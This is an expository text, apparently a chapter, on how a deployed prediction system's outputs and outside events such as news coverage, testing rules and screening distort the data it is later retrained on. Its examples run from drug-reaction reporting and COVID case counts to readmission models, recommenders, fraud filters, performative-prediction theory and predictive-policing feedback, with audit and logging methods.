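News can change official reports too. In 2007 GlaxoSmithKline began supplying New Zealand with a new version of Eltroxin, a thyroid-hormone tablet that about 70,000 people there took. The active ingredient was the same, but the inactive ingredients, size and colour were different. Between 1973 and the change, the national centre that collects reports of suspected side effects had received 14 reports about the hormone, according to Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator.

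The centre received its first report about the new tablets in October 2007. *New formulation of Eltroxin*, a bpacnz article for prescribers, records 43 reports in the eight months to mid-June 2008, when newspapers and television took up patients' complaints, and another 419 in the next seven weeks. More than 40% of all the reports came from members of the public, which bpacnz calls unusual unless the media have highlighted a problem. Medsafe's *Eltroxin update* (2009) puts the total at 1,384 by the end of 2008.

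Faasse, Gamble and colleagues, in *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, compared reports from the month before and the month after each of three television stories. The median number of reports a day rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first story and from 6 to 18.5 after the second. It rose from 12 to 15.5 after the third, which could have been chance. After the second story, only the symptoms it had mentioned increased significantly, so viewers seem to have responded to the details of the stories as well.

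The same thing happened a decade later with the antidepressant venlafaxine. New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a generic version in 2017, and television ran four stories about side effects between September and November 2018. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) found an average of 6 reports a month before any coverage and 79 a month while the television stories were running. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories featured, rose from 0.4 a month to 24, and reports of dizziness, which the stories did not mention, rose from 0.2 to 7. The switch is unlikely to explain an increase that began at least eight months later.

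Publicity can increase the number of reports in several ways. People may blame the tablets for symptoms they would have had anyway, or develop symptoms because they expect harm (the nocebo effect). They may also report a genuine reaction that they would otherwise have kept to themselves. MacKrill and colleagues cite estimates that national databases receive fewer than 10% of adverse reactions, so publicity could prompt people to report many real ones. bpacnz describes some evidence of a real problem with Eltroxin. Some patients got better when they stopped taking the tablets and worse when they started again, and the reports suggested that the drug had become less effective for some people.

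Later events in Israel show the danger of discounting such reports too heavily. According to *A natural experiment in mass media modulated pharmacokinetics*, the manufacturer attributed the New Zealand reports mainly to the media and did not tell Israel's health ministry about them when it registered the new tablets there in 2008. The tablets reached Israeli patients in February 2011, and health workers began hearing of patients with too much or too little thyroid hormone. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* notes that these workers did not yet know that the tablets had changed. Alarm about the new formula can hardly explain problems reported before people had heard of it.

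One scare can also distort records about other drugs. When France introduced a new version of the thyroid tablet Levothyrox in 2017, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, which *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* puts at 42% of all those collected that year. A system that looks for drugs with an unusually large share of all reports would have calculated a much smaller share for every other drug, even if that drug's safety and number of reports had not changed.

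### Changes in who gets tested

A count of confirmed cases depends on how many people are ill, how many of them get tested and how officials define a case. In February 2020 China widened its definition to include patients whom doctors had diagnosed from clinical signs. *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions, and Management of COVID-19 Cases* reports that this added more than 15,000 cases in a single day. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media*, which predicted Chinese case counts from posts on the social network Weibo, had to correct for that surge.

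A change in the detection rate can have a larger effect and be harder to spot. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* estimates that China detected 3.5% of its cases before 19 January 2020 and 36.6% afterwards. That increase would multiply reported cases by about ten even if infections stayed constant. The margins of error are wide, but even the top of the earlier range (8.3%) and the bottom of the later one (26.1%) imply a threefold rise.

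England changed several rules for testing and counting COVID-19 cases in early 2022. *Omicron SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England during February 2022* describes how people with a positive rapid test no longer needed a laboratory test to confirm it, so the case count came to depend more on whether they reported the result from home. The national figures began to include reinfections on 31 January. Free rapid tests ended on 1 April, according to *A 12-month projection to September 2022 of the COVID-19 epidemic*. Including reinfections would have raised the count and ending free tests would have lowered it, so a forecaster could not correct the series with one adjustment.

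One partial remedy is to analyze the period under each set of testing rules separately. *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* does this by estimating the share of missed cases for each of three sets of testing criteria. Pooling data from several countries reintroduces the problem, because testing rules also differ between countries. *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* found that 36% of the countries it examined left people without symptoms out of routine testing, and another 32% tested them only in certain circumstances.

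The counts could also influence the epidemic. The UK government set local restrictions partly according to how many positive tests each district recorded in a week. More testing in a district could raise its count and bring in restrictions, which would reduce infections. This is a feedback loop, but one driven by a count rather than a model. If a model's forecasts had determined where the extra tests went, the changes in the later records would have been feedback contamination.

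### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

Screening can change case counts over several years. South Korea's national cancer-screening programme, launched in 1999, did not cover the thyroid, but cheap ultrasound scans became widely available and many people had one. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, found that new thyroid cancer diagnoses rose from 46.6 per 100,000 adults in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012. They fell to 63.5 in 2015, after doctors had publicly criticised the screening and the media had taken up the issue. Annual deaths stayed at about 1 per 100,000 throughout.

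Kang and colleagues also compared income groups, because richer people get more scans.

| | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Had thyroid screening in the previous two years (mid-2012 to mid-2014) | 12.0% | 26.1% |
| New diagnoses per 100,000 (2012) | 84.8 | 148.3 |
| Deaths per 100,000 a year (2011–2015) | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Richer Koreans were diagnosed with thyroid cancer far more often than poorer ones but died of it slightly less often. They had lower rates of both diagnosis and death for lung cancer and stroke, which doctors are much less likely to diagnose needlessly. The extra thyroid cancers among richer people were therefore probably small tumours that would never have caused symptoms.

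Better treatment or earlier detection could in principle have kept deaths flat while the disease really became more common. Gilbert Welch, who studies overdiagnosis, argues in The ASCO Post's *South Korean study sparks warnings about the hazards of overscreening* that if screening were saving lives, deaths would fall or rise more slowly, but would not stay perfectly flat. The argument is strong but does not rule out a small real increase. Clinical Thyroidology for the Public, which summarises research for patients, reports that cancers found without screening also rose, by 18.7%, between 1999 and 2008.

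The screening boom changed the patient records as well as the number of cases. In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) compared patients by year of diagnosis. Deaths from thyroid cancer fell from 1.94 per 1,000 patient-years among those diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 among those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. Kim and colleagues worry that doctors had begun to miss dangerous tumours. Much of the change may have a simpler explanation, which is that when doctors stop diagnosing thousands of harmless tumours, the remaining patients are sicker on average, even if nobody's care has got worse. Whatever the cause, a survival model fitted to patients diagnosed in 2013 would have badly underestimated the risk for those diagnosed in 2018.

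### Random surveys, wastewater and deaths

During the pandemic, two large surveys in England, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) survey and REACT-1, tested people chosen at random, whether or not they felt ill. Because the organisers chose whom to invite, changes in the testing rules and in people's willingness to seek a test affected the results much less. This makes a random survey the nearest thing to a proper reference measurement for infections.

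Researchers used the surveys to correct the ordinary case counts. *The local burden of disease during the first wave* estimated how many cases the wider testing of late spring 2020 would have found if it had existed from the start. It then used the ONS pilot survey to work out what share of all infections that testing detected, and scaled up the earlier counts accordingly. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* used random surveys to correct the test counts of individual districts.

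The REACT-1 survey also revealed shifts in the timing of reported cases that the case counts alone would not have shown. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months* compared the survey's results with reported cases in England. Reported cases ran 3 days behind the survey from May to December 2020, 7 days ahead of it from the end of December 2020 to July 2021, and 1 day behind it from September 2021 to March 2022. A model that had learned the 2020 lag would have been off by 10 days in the spring of 2021.

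Random surveys are expensive because few people are infected at any one time, so the samples must be large. The ONS pilot estimated that about 0.25% of people in England would test positive in May 2020 and 0.03% by early July. At the lower rate, a sample of 10,000 people would contain about three infections, far too few to show a trend. By April 2021 the ONS was testing 139,948 people in two weeks, according to *Changing composition of SARS-CoV-2 lineages and rise of Delta variant in England*. The survey sampled only private households, so it missed people in care homes and prisons. People who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse.

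Wastewater testing is a cheaper check. Infected people shed the virus in their faeces, so laboratories can measure its genetic material in sewage without anyone seeking a test or answering a survey. But the amount each person sheds varies over the course of the illness and can differ between variants, and heavy rain dilutes the samples. Wastewater data are therefore more useful for tracking whether infections are rising or falling than for estimating how many people are infected.

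Death counts depend less on people's decisions to seek care, which is why they were so informative in South Korea and in the English swine-flu epidemic. But deaths come later than confirmed cases. Lampos and colleagues' search score led cases by 17 days and deaths by 22. The number of deaths per infection also changes with vaccines, treatments and variants, so the same number of deaths can correspond to very different numbers of infections.

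Death counts also depend on definitions. The headline British figure counted people who died within 28 days of a positive test, so it missed anyone who died without testing positive. China reported only six COVID-19 deaths between April 2020 and April 2022, and *Biases in COVID-19 Case and Death Definitions* argues that very narrow definitions were a significant reason the number was so low.

In all these cases, the link between the records and the illness changed while the records kept arriving in their usual form. A check for missing or malformed data would have found nothing wrong with the Korean diagnoses or the English case counts. Retraining on the latest data would not have solved the problem either, because the model would have learned a link that reflected that month's headlines and testing rules.

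## Tracing where a system's outputs enter its later data

Contaminated records usually look normal, so anyone who runs or audits a system that retrains on its own data has to find out how each part of that data came about. Most of this work is asking people how they do their jobs and checking how software fills in the database.

### Four questions about each part of the data

A training set contains inputs, which the model uses to make its estimate, and labels, which it learns to predict. It also depends on an inclusion rule, which determines the cases that get into the data. For every input, label and inclusion rule, the auditor should ask:

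1. Who or what produced it?
2. Could they have seen the model's output, or something that depended on it?
3. Did the output decide whether the record exists?
4. How long does the effect take to appear?

A laboratory measures the lactate in a patient's blood only because a doctor suspected something and ordered the test. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* points out that a sepsis model will learn to treat the order itself as a sign of sepsis, and will get worse if the hospital starts ordering the test more often. The same thing would happen if the model's own alarms prompted the extra tests.

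The second question applies to patients as well as staff. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of patients who exaggerate their symptoms because they know a "high-risk" rating brings extra care after they leave hospital. Their answers then go into the records as inputs.

Inclusion rules are easy to overlook because they don't appear as a column in the data. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and attempts. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136 because the centre had begun applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group the figure was still 22, so the model had not deteriorated. This was drift, not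 feedback, but an auditor who didn't know about the change could easily have blamed the model.

The delay determines which retraining will first include the effect. A long gap between prediction and outcome also gives people more time to act on the prediction, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that feedback loops are especially likely when the gap is long.

### Drawing the causal diagram

A causal diagram has an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, use one for a model that predicts whether a patient will make an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. A clinician sees the predicted risk and either books a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one. With an arrow added for retraining, the diagram looks like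 this:

```
patient's condition → risk score → follow-up → readmission → next model
patient's condition → follow-up
patient's condition → readmission
other influences on the clinician → follow-up
```

The other influences might include the model's recent performance. The risk score can contaminate anything in the training set that can be reached by following the diagram's arrows forward from the score. Here the arrows lead to readmission but not to the patient's condition at discharge.

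It helps to draw a thing and the record of it separately. A patient's symptoms may not depend on the model, but the symptoms they report might. Readmission also needs splitting, into the patient getting worse and the hospital deciding to admit them, because the score could influence that decision directly:

```
risk score → follow-up → health after discharge → recorded readmission
risk score → recorded readmission
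```

Feng and colleagues call the second path a circular definition. Hospitals may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom the model has already rated as high-risk. Suppose 50 patients would have been readmitted without the model. Follow-up keeps ten of them well, while doctors admit ten others who could have gone home, because the model gave them high scores. The hospital still records 50 readmissions, so neither effect is visible in the total, even though 20 of the labels have changed.

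### A readmission model, a video recommender and a fraud filter

Feng and colleagues list six ways in which using the readmission model could bias its data. Two are circular definitions and interfering medical interventions, which here are follow-up appointments that depend on the score. Clinicians may also run the model only on certain patients, such as difficult cases (selection bias), or use it in settings it was not meant for, such as outpatient visits (off-label use). Patients may join or leave the hospital system because of the model, and insurers may pay different amounts for a treatment depending on the predicted risk. These are possibilities to check, and the researchers simulated only the interfering interventions.

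Some of these biases can combine with ordinary gaps in the data. Davis and colleagues note that their count of readmissions may miss patients who were readmitted at a different hospital. If the model leads some patients to go elsewhere, the number of missing readmissions will depend on the model.

The table applies the questions to this model and two others.

| | Readmission model | Video recommender | Fraud filter |
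|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that the output can change | Reported symptoms, earlier admissions | Viewing history, a video's past watch rate | An account's history of suspected fraud |
| Who produces the label | Staff who decide on readmission | Viewers | Investigators and customers |
| Could they have seen the output? | Yes, if the score is in the patient's file | They see the feed it produced | Investigators see the alert, and customers may notice a block |
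| What decides whether a record exists | Which patients clinicians run it on, and where patients go | Which videos the recommender shows | Which payments the filter allows |
| Delay | 30 days for readmission, longer for patients' trust | Often minutes for clicks, longer for changes in taste | Often days for fraud, longer to confirm a payment as genuine |

For the recommender, the main problem is missing data on which items users were shown. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) draws arrows from a user's preferences to the items they are shown, and from those items to the ones they interact with. If the operator keeps only the interactions, nobody can distinguish a video the user ignored from one that never appeared. Amazon-style public shopping datasets have this gap. To fill it, *LoopMemGR* (2026) runs a simulated recommender over each user's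 history and marks as "skipped" any item in the simulated list that the user did not choose next. This produces a complete log, but the user may never have seen the items marked as skipped.

Randomly inserting some videos into people's feeds fixes only part of the data. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses test data from KuaiRand, a dataset with such random insertions. Whether a person watched a randomly inserted video is a fairly clean label. But the viewing histories and past watch rates used as inputs come from the ordinary feed, where the recommender chose what to show. The auditor therefore has to ask the questions about each input and label separately.

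If a fraud filter allows a fraudulent payment, the customer will probably complain, which reveals the mistake. But if it blocks a genuine payment, the payment never goes through and nobody finds out whether it was fraud. According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), operators commonly reuse blocked payments as confirmed examples of fraud when they train the next model. If a filter blocks 100 payments and 70 are fraudulent, the next model trains on 30 genuine payments that the filter mislabelled as fraud.

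The labels for allowed payments are also unreliable. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that investigators can check only a small number of alerts, and that the other labels depend on customers, some of whom rarely look at their statements. An unreported fraud therefore looks like a genuine payment. Delays in labelling also bias the data. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes that fraud labels arrive quickly, while most genuine payments get their label only after a fixed waiting period. An operator who retrained on last week's labelled payments would therefore be using data with far too high a share of fraud.

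*SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a system that scores payments from 1 to 5 and by default blocks those scoring 4 or 5. To judge which payments scoring 4 it could safely release, the system uses the known outcomes of similar payments that scored 3 and went through. This relies on the two groups being alike, but the filter scored them differently because of some difference between them.

### What to log

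Operators cannot reconstruct much of this information later, so they need to record it when each decision is made.

| Entry | Why a later analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Case identifier and time | To match the decision with its outcome |
| Model version | To know which model could have influenced the case |
| Inputs as they stood at the time | Because other software may overwrite them |
| Output, including low scores | Because a low score can also change what people do |
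| Whether the output was shown, and whether anyone saw it | Because an unopened alert probably changed nothing |
| Action taken, and who or what chose it | To separate the model's choices from people's |
| Probability of that action | To correct for some actions being more common than others |
| Label, with its source and date | To distinguish an observed outcome from a guess by the model |

Much of this list follows the design of Microsoft's Decision Service, which chose news stories for the MSN homepage. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes how the system logs each decision. When it makes a decision, it records the inputs, the action and the action's probability under a unique key. If a reader clicks, it uses the key to attach the click to that decision. It also records which model made the choice.

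The Decision Service's developers had seen several simpler designs fail. Some systems stored a pointer to a database instead of the inputs themselves, so another program could have changed the values before anyone trained on the record. MSN's editors sometimes overrode the model and chose the story themselves, and a typical system would log the editors' story with the probability of the model's choice. Clickbait also gained an unfair lead because clicks on it arrived sooner. The Decision Service prevents this by waiting the same length of time for every outcome, ten minutes at MSN, before training on it.

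People are most likely to leave the probability of an action, called its propensity, out of the log. The MSN system picked a story at random 33% of the time and otherwise used the model's top-ranked story. With ten stories to choose from, the top-ranked story had a 70.3% chance of appearing and each of the others had 3.3%. Over 1,000 visits, the top-ranked story might get 70 clicks and another story 3, but the first would have appeared about 703 times and the second about 33 times, so their click rates would be similar (10% and 9%). The top-ranked story can differ between readers, so the log needs to include the probability for each decision, not just an average.

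Even a perfect log can't contain the outcomes of actions the system never takes. If a fraud filter blocks every payment that scores 5, the log will correctly record the probability of allowing one as zero, but there will be no outcomes of allowed payments with that score to learn from.

Hospitals have a different difficulty, because a clinician makes the choice and software has no record of its probability. Statisticians have to estimate that probability from what the clinician knew, so the log should include practical details such as whether any appointments were free. Feng and colleagues point out that such estimates assume the records capture everything relevant to the choice, which no one can confirm from the data.

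The health-data standards body HL7 is developing a standard, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, that covers part of this log. It requires a label on every health record that AI has produced or altered. The label does not indicate how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. Details such as the model version, the inputs and the human reviewer are optional, so a hospital could follow the standard and still lack most of the information in the table. The label also leaves out data that AI has influenced but not written. For example, a normal blood-pressure reading would not get the label just because a nurse had given fluids in response to an alarm.

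### When other models act on the same cases

A model's log can be complete and still miss the influence of another model. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated a hospital that used one model to predict kidney injury and later built another to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. If the first model helps doctors prevent some of those injuries, it also prevents some of the deaths. The second model then learns that patients who arrived in a dangerous condition tended to survive, and in the simulation this made its predictions less accurate. The second model's log would not show this influence, because nobody had used that model yet.

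For the second model this is drift, since its own outputs did not cause the change, but the auditor still has to trace it. Two models can also interfere with each other while both are running. If a doctor changes a patient's treatment because of one model's prediction, the other model's prediction is out of date once the patient's condition changes. Vaid and colleagues recommend rerunning all the relevant models after each such change.

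Even models that only diagnose can change their later data. If staff use them to treat the sickest patients first, severe symptoms will predict bad outcomes less strongly, although the models cannot change a disease that a patient already has.

Recommenders have a similar problem. *Towards the Evaluation of Recommender Systems with Impressions* (Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and Cremonesi) points out that a log of what users were shown mixes the effects of the recommender, search results and business rules. Each entry therefore has to record which system chose the item.

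Vaid and colleagues propose that the software that delivers predictions to doctors should also record whether the doctors act on them. They warn that without such records, hospitals may have to exclude every patient with a positive prediction from future training data. They acknowledge that the proposal has a serious drawback, because hospitals would have to stop using their models until the software could do this. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to promptly start tracking affected patients and governments to issue guidelines.

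The proposal is sound, but a record of which predictions doctors acted on would be incomplete. A doctor who sees a low score may order fewer tests, which can affect the patient as much as an alarm would. Vaid and colleagues simulated such neglect, but their option of removing affected patients from the data covers only positive predictions. After an alarm, a doctor may also give a treatment they would have given anyway. It is therefore better to keep one log per patient, covering every model and both high and low scores, and to analyze later what caused the treatment.

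### Influence that leaves no log entry

Some influence never passes through the software. A nurse might mention a high score to a colleague who never opens the alert. A doctor who has used a model for two years might learn to recognise the kind of patient it flags, and treat such patients differently on a ward that doesn't have the model. These habits build up slowly, so an audit soon after launch may miss them.

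News coverage can spread a model's influence much further. Balcarcel and colleagues repeat an example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, in which news outlets report a model's forecast that the price of oil will rise by $20 in the next week. Traders buy at once and push the price past the forecast. The market's records contain every purchase but nothing that connects it to the model.

People who stop using a system are also hard to trace. As Pagan and colleagues point out, a company may not notice that speakers with a foreign accent have given up on its voice assistant.

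A record with no log entry may therefore still be contaminated. The auditor can add these paths to the diagram as dotted arrows, ask staff how their work has changed, and note the dates of launches and news stories. Measuring the effect requires a comparison with people the model has not reached. Comparing two groups of patients on the same ward would not reveal a change in a doctor's habits, because the same doctor would treat both.

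## Estimating how strong the loop is and where retraining leads

A causal diagram can show that a model's outputs affect its later data, but not by how much. The operator also needs to know whether repeated retraining will make the predictions settle down, swing back and forth or keep growing. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the basic theory in *Performative Prediction* by treating the data as dependent on the model.

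### Stable models and optimal models

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying the model. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the size of the model's error on a record $z$. Perdomo and colleagues judge a model by its average loss on the data that appear once people are using it:

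$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Retraining has a narrower goal. It takes the records from the current model's time in use as given, and finds the parameters that fit them best:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it already fits the data it gives rise to. A model is optimal if no other model has a lower average loss when each is tested on the data it gives rise to.

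Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% when the model predicts 50%, and rises by 2 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the prediction.

| Model | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
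| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overestimates the chance of heads but still has the lowest error, because its prediction pushes the coin further towards heads and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to the average loss. If heads stood for a patient's death, this model would be undesirable because its predictions would make death more likely.

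### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on how far the data distribution can move per unit change in the model's parameters. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average shift in the records that would turn one into the other. The curvature $\gamma$ is the lowest rate at which the loss bends upwards as the parameters change. The smoothness constant $\beta$ is the highest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as either the parameters or the data change.

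The condition works because changing the current model changes the next one by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as much. If that factor is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model. High curvature helps because a shift in the data then moves the best parameters less.

A system that violates the condition may still settle, but Perdomo and colleagues give examples that never do. In the simplest, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the model's prediction switches between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists. The hospital whose alarm kept switching on and off had the same problem, because a fixed threshold turns a tiny change in a prediction into a large change in what staff do.

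Neural networks do not meet the curvature requirement, because their loss can rise and fall many times as the parameters vary. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead requires the loss to be curved as a function of the model's predictions. Squared error meets this requirement for any kind of model. The proof still assumes that the feedback is weak.

Weak feedback also bounds the distance between stable and optimal models, but retraining can still converge to the model with the highest average loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case where this happens whenever the sensitivity is between half the convergence theorem's limit and the limit itself, a range in which the theorem still guarantees convergence.

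The theorem is hard to use in an audit because $\varepsilon$ is a bound that must hold for every pair of models the operator might deploy, and the operator has data from only a few of those models.

### Following one prediction through retraining

Hardt makes stronger assumptions and gets a formula that an operator can fit to data. The model minimises squared error, so its best prediction for any kind of case is the average outcome. That average is a stable signal $s$ plus $b$ times the current prediction, where $b$ is the strength of the feedback. Training may also include a penalty $d$ on large predictions, a form of regularization. The next prediction is then

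$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1 + d}$$

Suppose that visitors would watch a video for 10 minutes if the platform gave it no extra prominence, and that each minute of predicted watch time adds half a minute of actual watch time by moving the video up the page. The signal is 10 and $b$ is 0.5. Starting from a prediction of 0, the platform records 10 minutes and retrains. The new prediction makes the video more prominent, so visitors watch for $10 + 0.5 \times 10 = 15$ minutes. After the next retraining, they watch for 17.5 minutes. With further retraining, the predictions approach 20. The table compares this case with other values of $b$ and $d$, keeping the signal at 10.

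| Round | $b=0.5$, $d=0$ | $b=-0.5$, $d=0$ | $b=1.2$, $d=0$ | $b=1.2$, $d=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 22 | 12 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 36.4 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 53.7 | 19.7 |
| Long run | 20 | 6.7 | Grows without limit | 33.3 |

A negative $b$ describes a self-negating loop, in which the predictions overshoot and undershoot before settling below the signal. In general the predictions converge when $b$ lies between $-(1+d)$ and $1+d$, and they converge to

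$$f = \frac{s}{1 + d - b}$$

With $b = 1.2$ and no penalty, each extra minute of predicted watch time produces more than a minute of extra watching, so both keep growing. A real platform would run out of prominent places to put the video, so the straight-line rule would eventually fail. With a penalty of 0.5, the same loop settles. The penalty is a form of regularization, which normally stops a model from fitting noise, but here it damps the feedback.

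With the penalty, the prediction settles at 33.3, but visitors then watch for $10 + 1.2 \times 33.3 = 50$ minutes. The model therefore underestimates the recorded watch time by a third, and its prediction is more than three times the signal.

### Recovering the feedback from two updates

Hardt shows that three successive predictions are enough to calculate both unknowns. In the first column of the table, the predictions rise by 5 (from 10 to 15) and then by 2.5. The signal is the same in both updates, so subtracting one prediction from the next cancels it, and each change is $b/(1+d)$ times the previous one. With no penalty, $b = 2.5/5 = 0.5$. The recursion then gives the signal as $15 - 0.5 \times 10 = 10$. The operator can now calculate the stable point, $10/(1-0.5) = 20$, without waiting for retraining to reach it.

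The calculation fails if anything else changes between updates. Suppose a school holiday raises the signal from 10 to 12 just before the last of these retrainings. The next prediction is $12 + 0.5 \times 15 = 19.5$ instead of 17.5, so the changes are 5 and 4.5. The operator would estimate $b$ as 0.9 and the signal as 6, and would expect predictions to settle at 60 when they would actually settle at 24. If the signal had fallen to 8 instead, the estimate of $b$ would be 0.1, and the loop would seem very weak. The operator cannot separate a change in the signal from feedback using only three predictions, and Hardt says that estimating $b$ under outside drift requires further assumptions about how the signal and the feedback evolve.

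Sampling error causes a similar difficulty. Hardt's derivation assumes unlimited data, but real averages are noisy, and the noise matters more as the predictions settle. Once they have gone from 18.75 to 19.38 to 19.69 minutes, a last figure that is 0.2 minutes too high raises the estimate of $b$ from 0.5 to about 0.8. The estimate is therefore most reliable soon after a large change to the model. The formula also assumes that each model learns only from the latest round of data, so an operator who pools old and new records cannot use it unchanged.

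### A settled model can still be wrong

The prediction of 20 minutes is twice the signal, but no accuracy check would reveal this, because visitors do watch for 20 minutes. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, similarly give conditions under which, if users follow the predictions closely, the measured errors shrink towards zero because the predictions keep entering the data. Low error on recent records is therefore not evidence that a model has found the stable signal.

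Hardt claims only that retraining recovers the direction of the signal. If $b$ is the same for every video, all the predictions are too high by the same factor and the best video still ranks first. That would be good enough for a recommender, which needs the order of the videos rather than the exact minutes. A platform that uses only the order can also rescale its predictions after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the right order however strong the positive feedback is, as long as it is equal across videos.

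Equal feedback is a strong assumption. A prominent position might increase viewing time a lot for a comedy clip but only a little for a documentary. Suppose that the documentary has a signal of 12 and a $b$ of 0.2, while the clip has a signal of 10 and a $b$ of 0.5. The documentary settles at 15 minutes and the clip at 20, so retraining puts the clip first and keeps it there, even though its signal is lower. Hardt's method can estimate $b$ separately for each kind of case, provided that the prediction for that kind has changed between updates and nothing else has.

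### Runaway selection in predictive policing

So far, the platform has received some data about every video. The loop behaves differently when people collect data only where the model sends them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this case with an urn model, a standard device in probability theory.

The urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in area A and a black ball for every recorded crime in area B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, send their one officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Patrols therefore follow the recorded crimes, and new records come only from patrols. If the urn holds $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls, and a visit finds crime with probability $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$, the chance that the next record comes from B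 is

$$\frac{n_B \lambda_B}{n_A \lambda_A + n_B \lambda_B}$$

Patrols are misallocated because the number of existing records counts as much as the crime rate. Suppose visits find crime 20% of the time in area A and 30% of the time in area B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, which would send 60% of them to B. The table starts with ten records from each area and shows the average result of 100 visits per round.

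| After round | Records from A | Records from B | Patrols sent to B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 56% |
| 2 | 28.9 | 41.7 | 59% |
| 3 | 37.1 | 59.4 | 62% |
| 10 | 84.8 | 197.8 | 70% |

The share passes the correct value in the third round and keeps rising. If the police sent exactly 60 of 100 patrols to B, they would record 18 crimes there and 8 in A. B would supply 69% of the new records, so its share of the next patrols would rise above 60% again.

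Ensign and colleagues proved that the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even if the crime rates are 10% and 11%. If the rates are equal, the patrols settle at a random split that depends on the starting records. When their urn model starts with one ball for each area, every split is equally likely, and the system never learns that the rates are equal.

These proofs describe long-run behavior, which can take a very long time to appear. In the example above, B's share takes more than 400 rounds to pass 90%. With rates of 10% and 11% and the same starting records, B's share would reach only 61% after about 24,000 visits, ignoring chance. Systems that discard old records can shift faster, because each new record carries more weight. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with 1% of the balls disappearing each day. Estimated drug use would have justified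 sending 57% of patrols to the busier area, but that area's share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

### Correcting the urn

One correction is to discard a share of the crimes discovered in each area equal to the share of patrols sent there. Suppose that 90% of patrols go to one area and 10% to another, and that both areas have a crime rate of 20%. Out of 100 visits, officers find 18 crimes in the first area and 2 in the second. The police then drop 90% of the crimes from the first area and 10% from the second. On average they keep 1.8 from each, so the records show the same amount of crime in both areas.

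The police could instead keep every record and count each one as 1 divided by the probability of the patrol, which gives 20 for each area. Both methods need the logged probability of each patrol, and neither helps with an area that gets no patrols.

Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, since people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If the system gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the estimate no longer runs away, but the busier Oakland area's share stays permanently too high, at about 60% instead of the correct 57%, according to Ensign and colleagues' formula.

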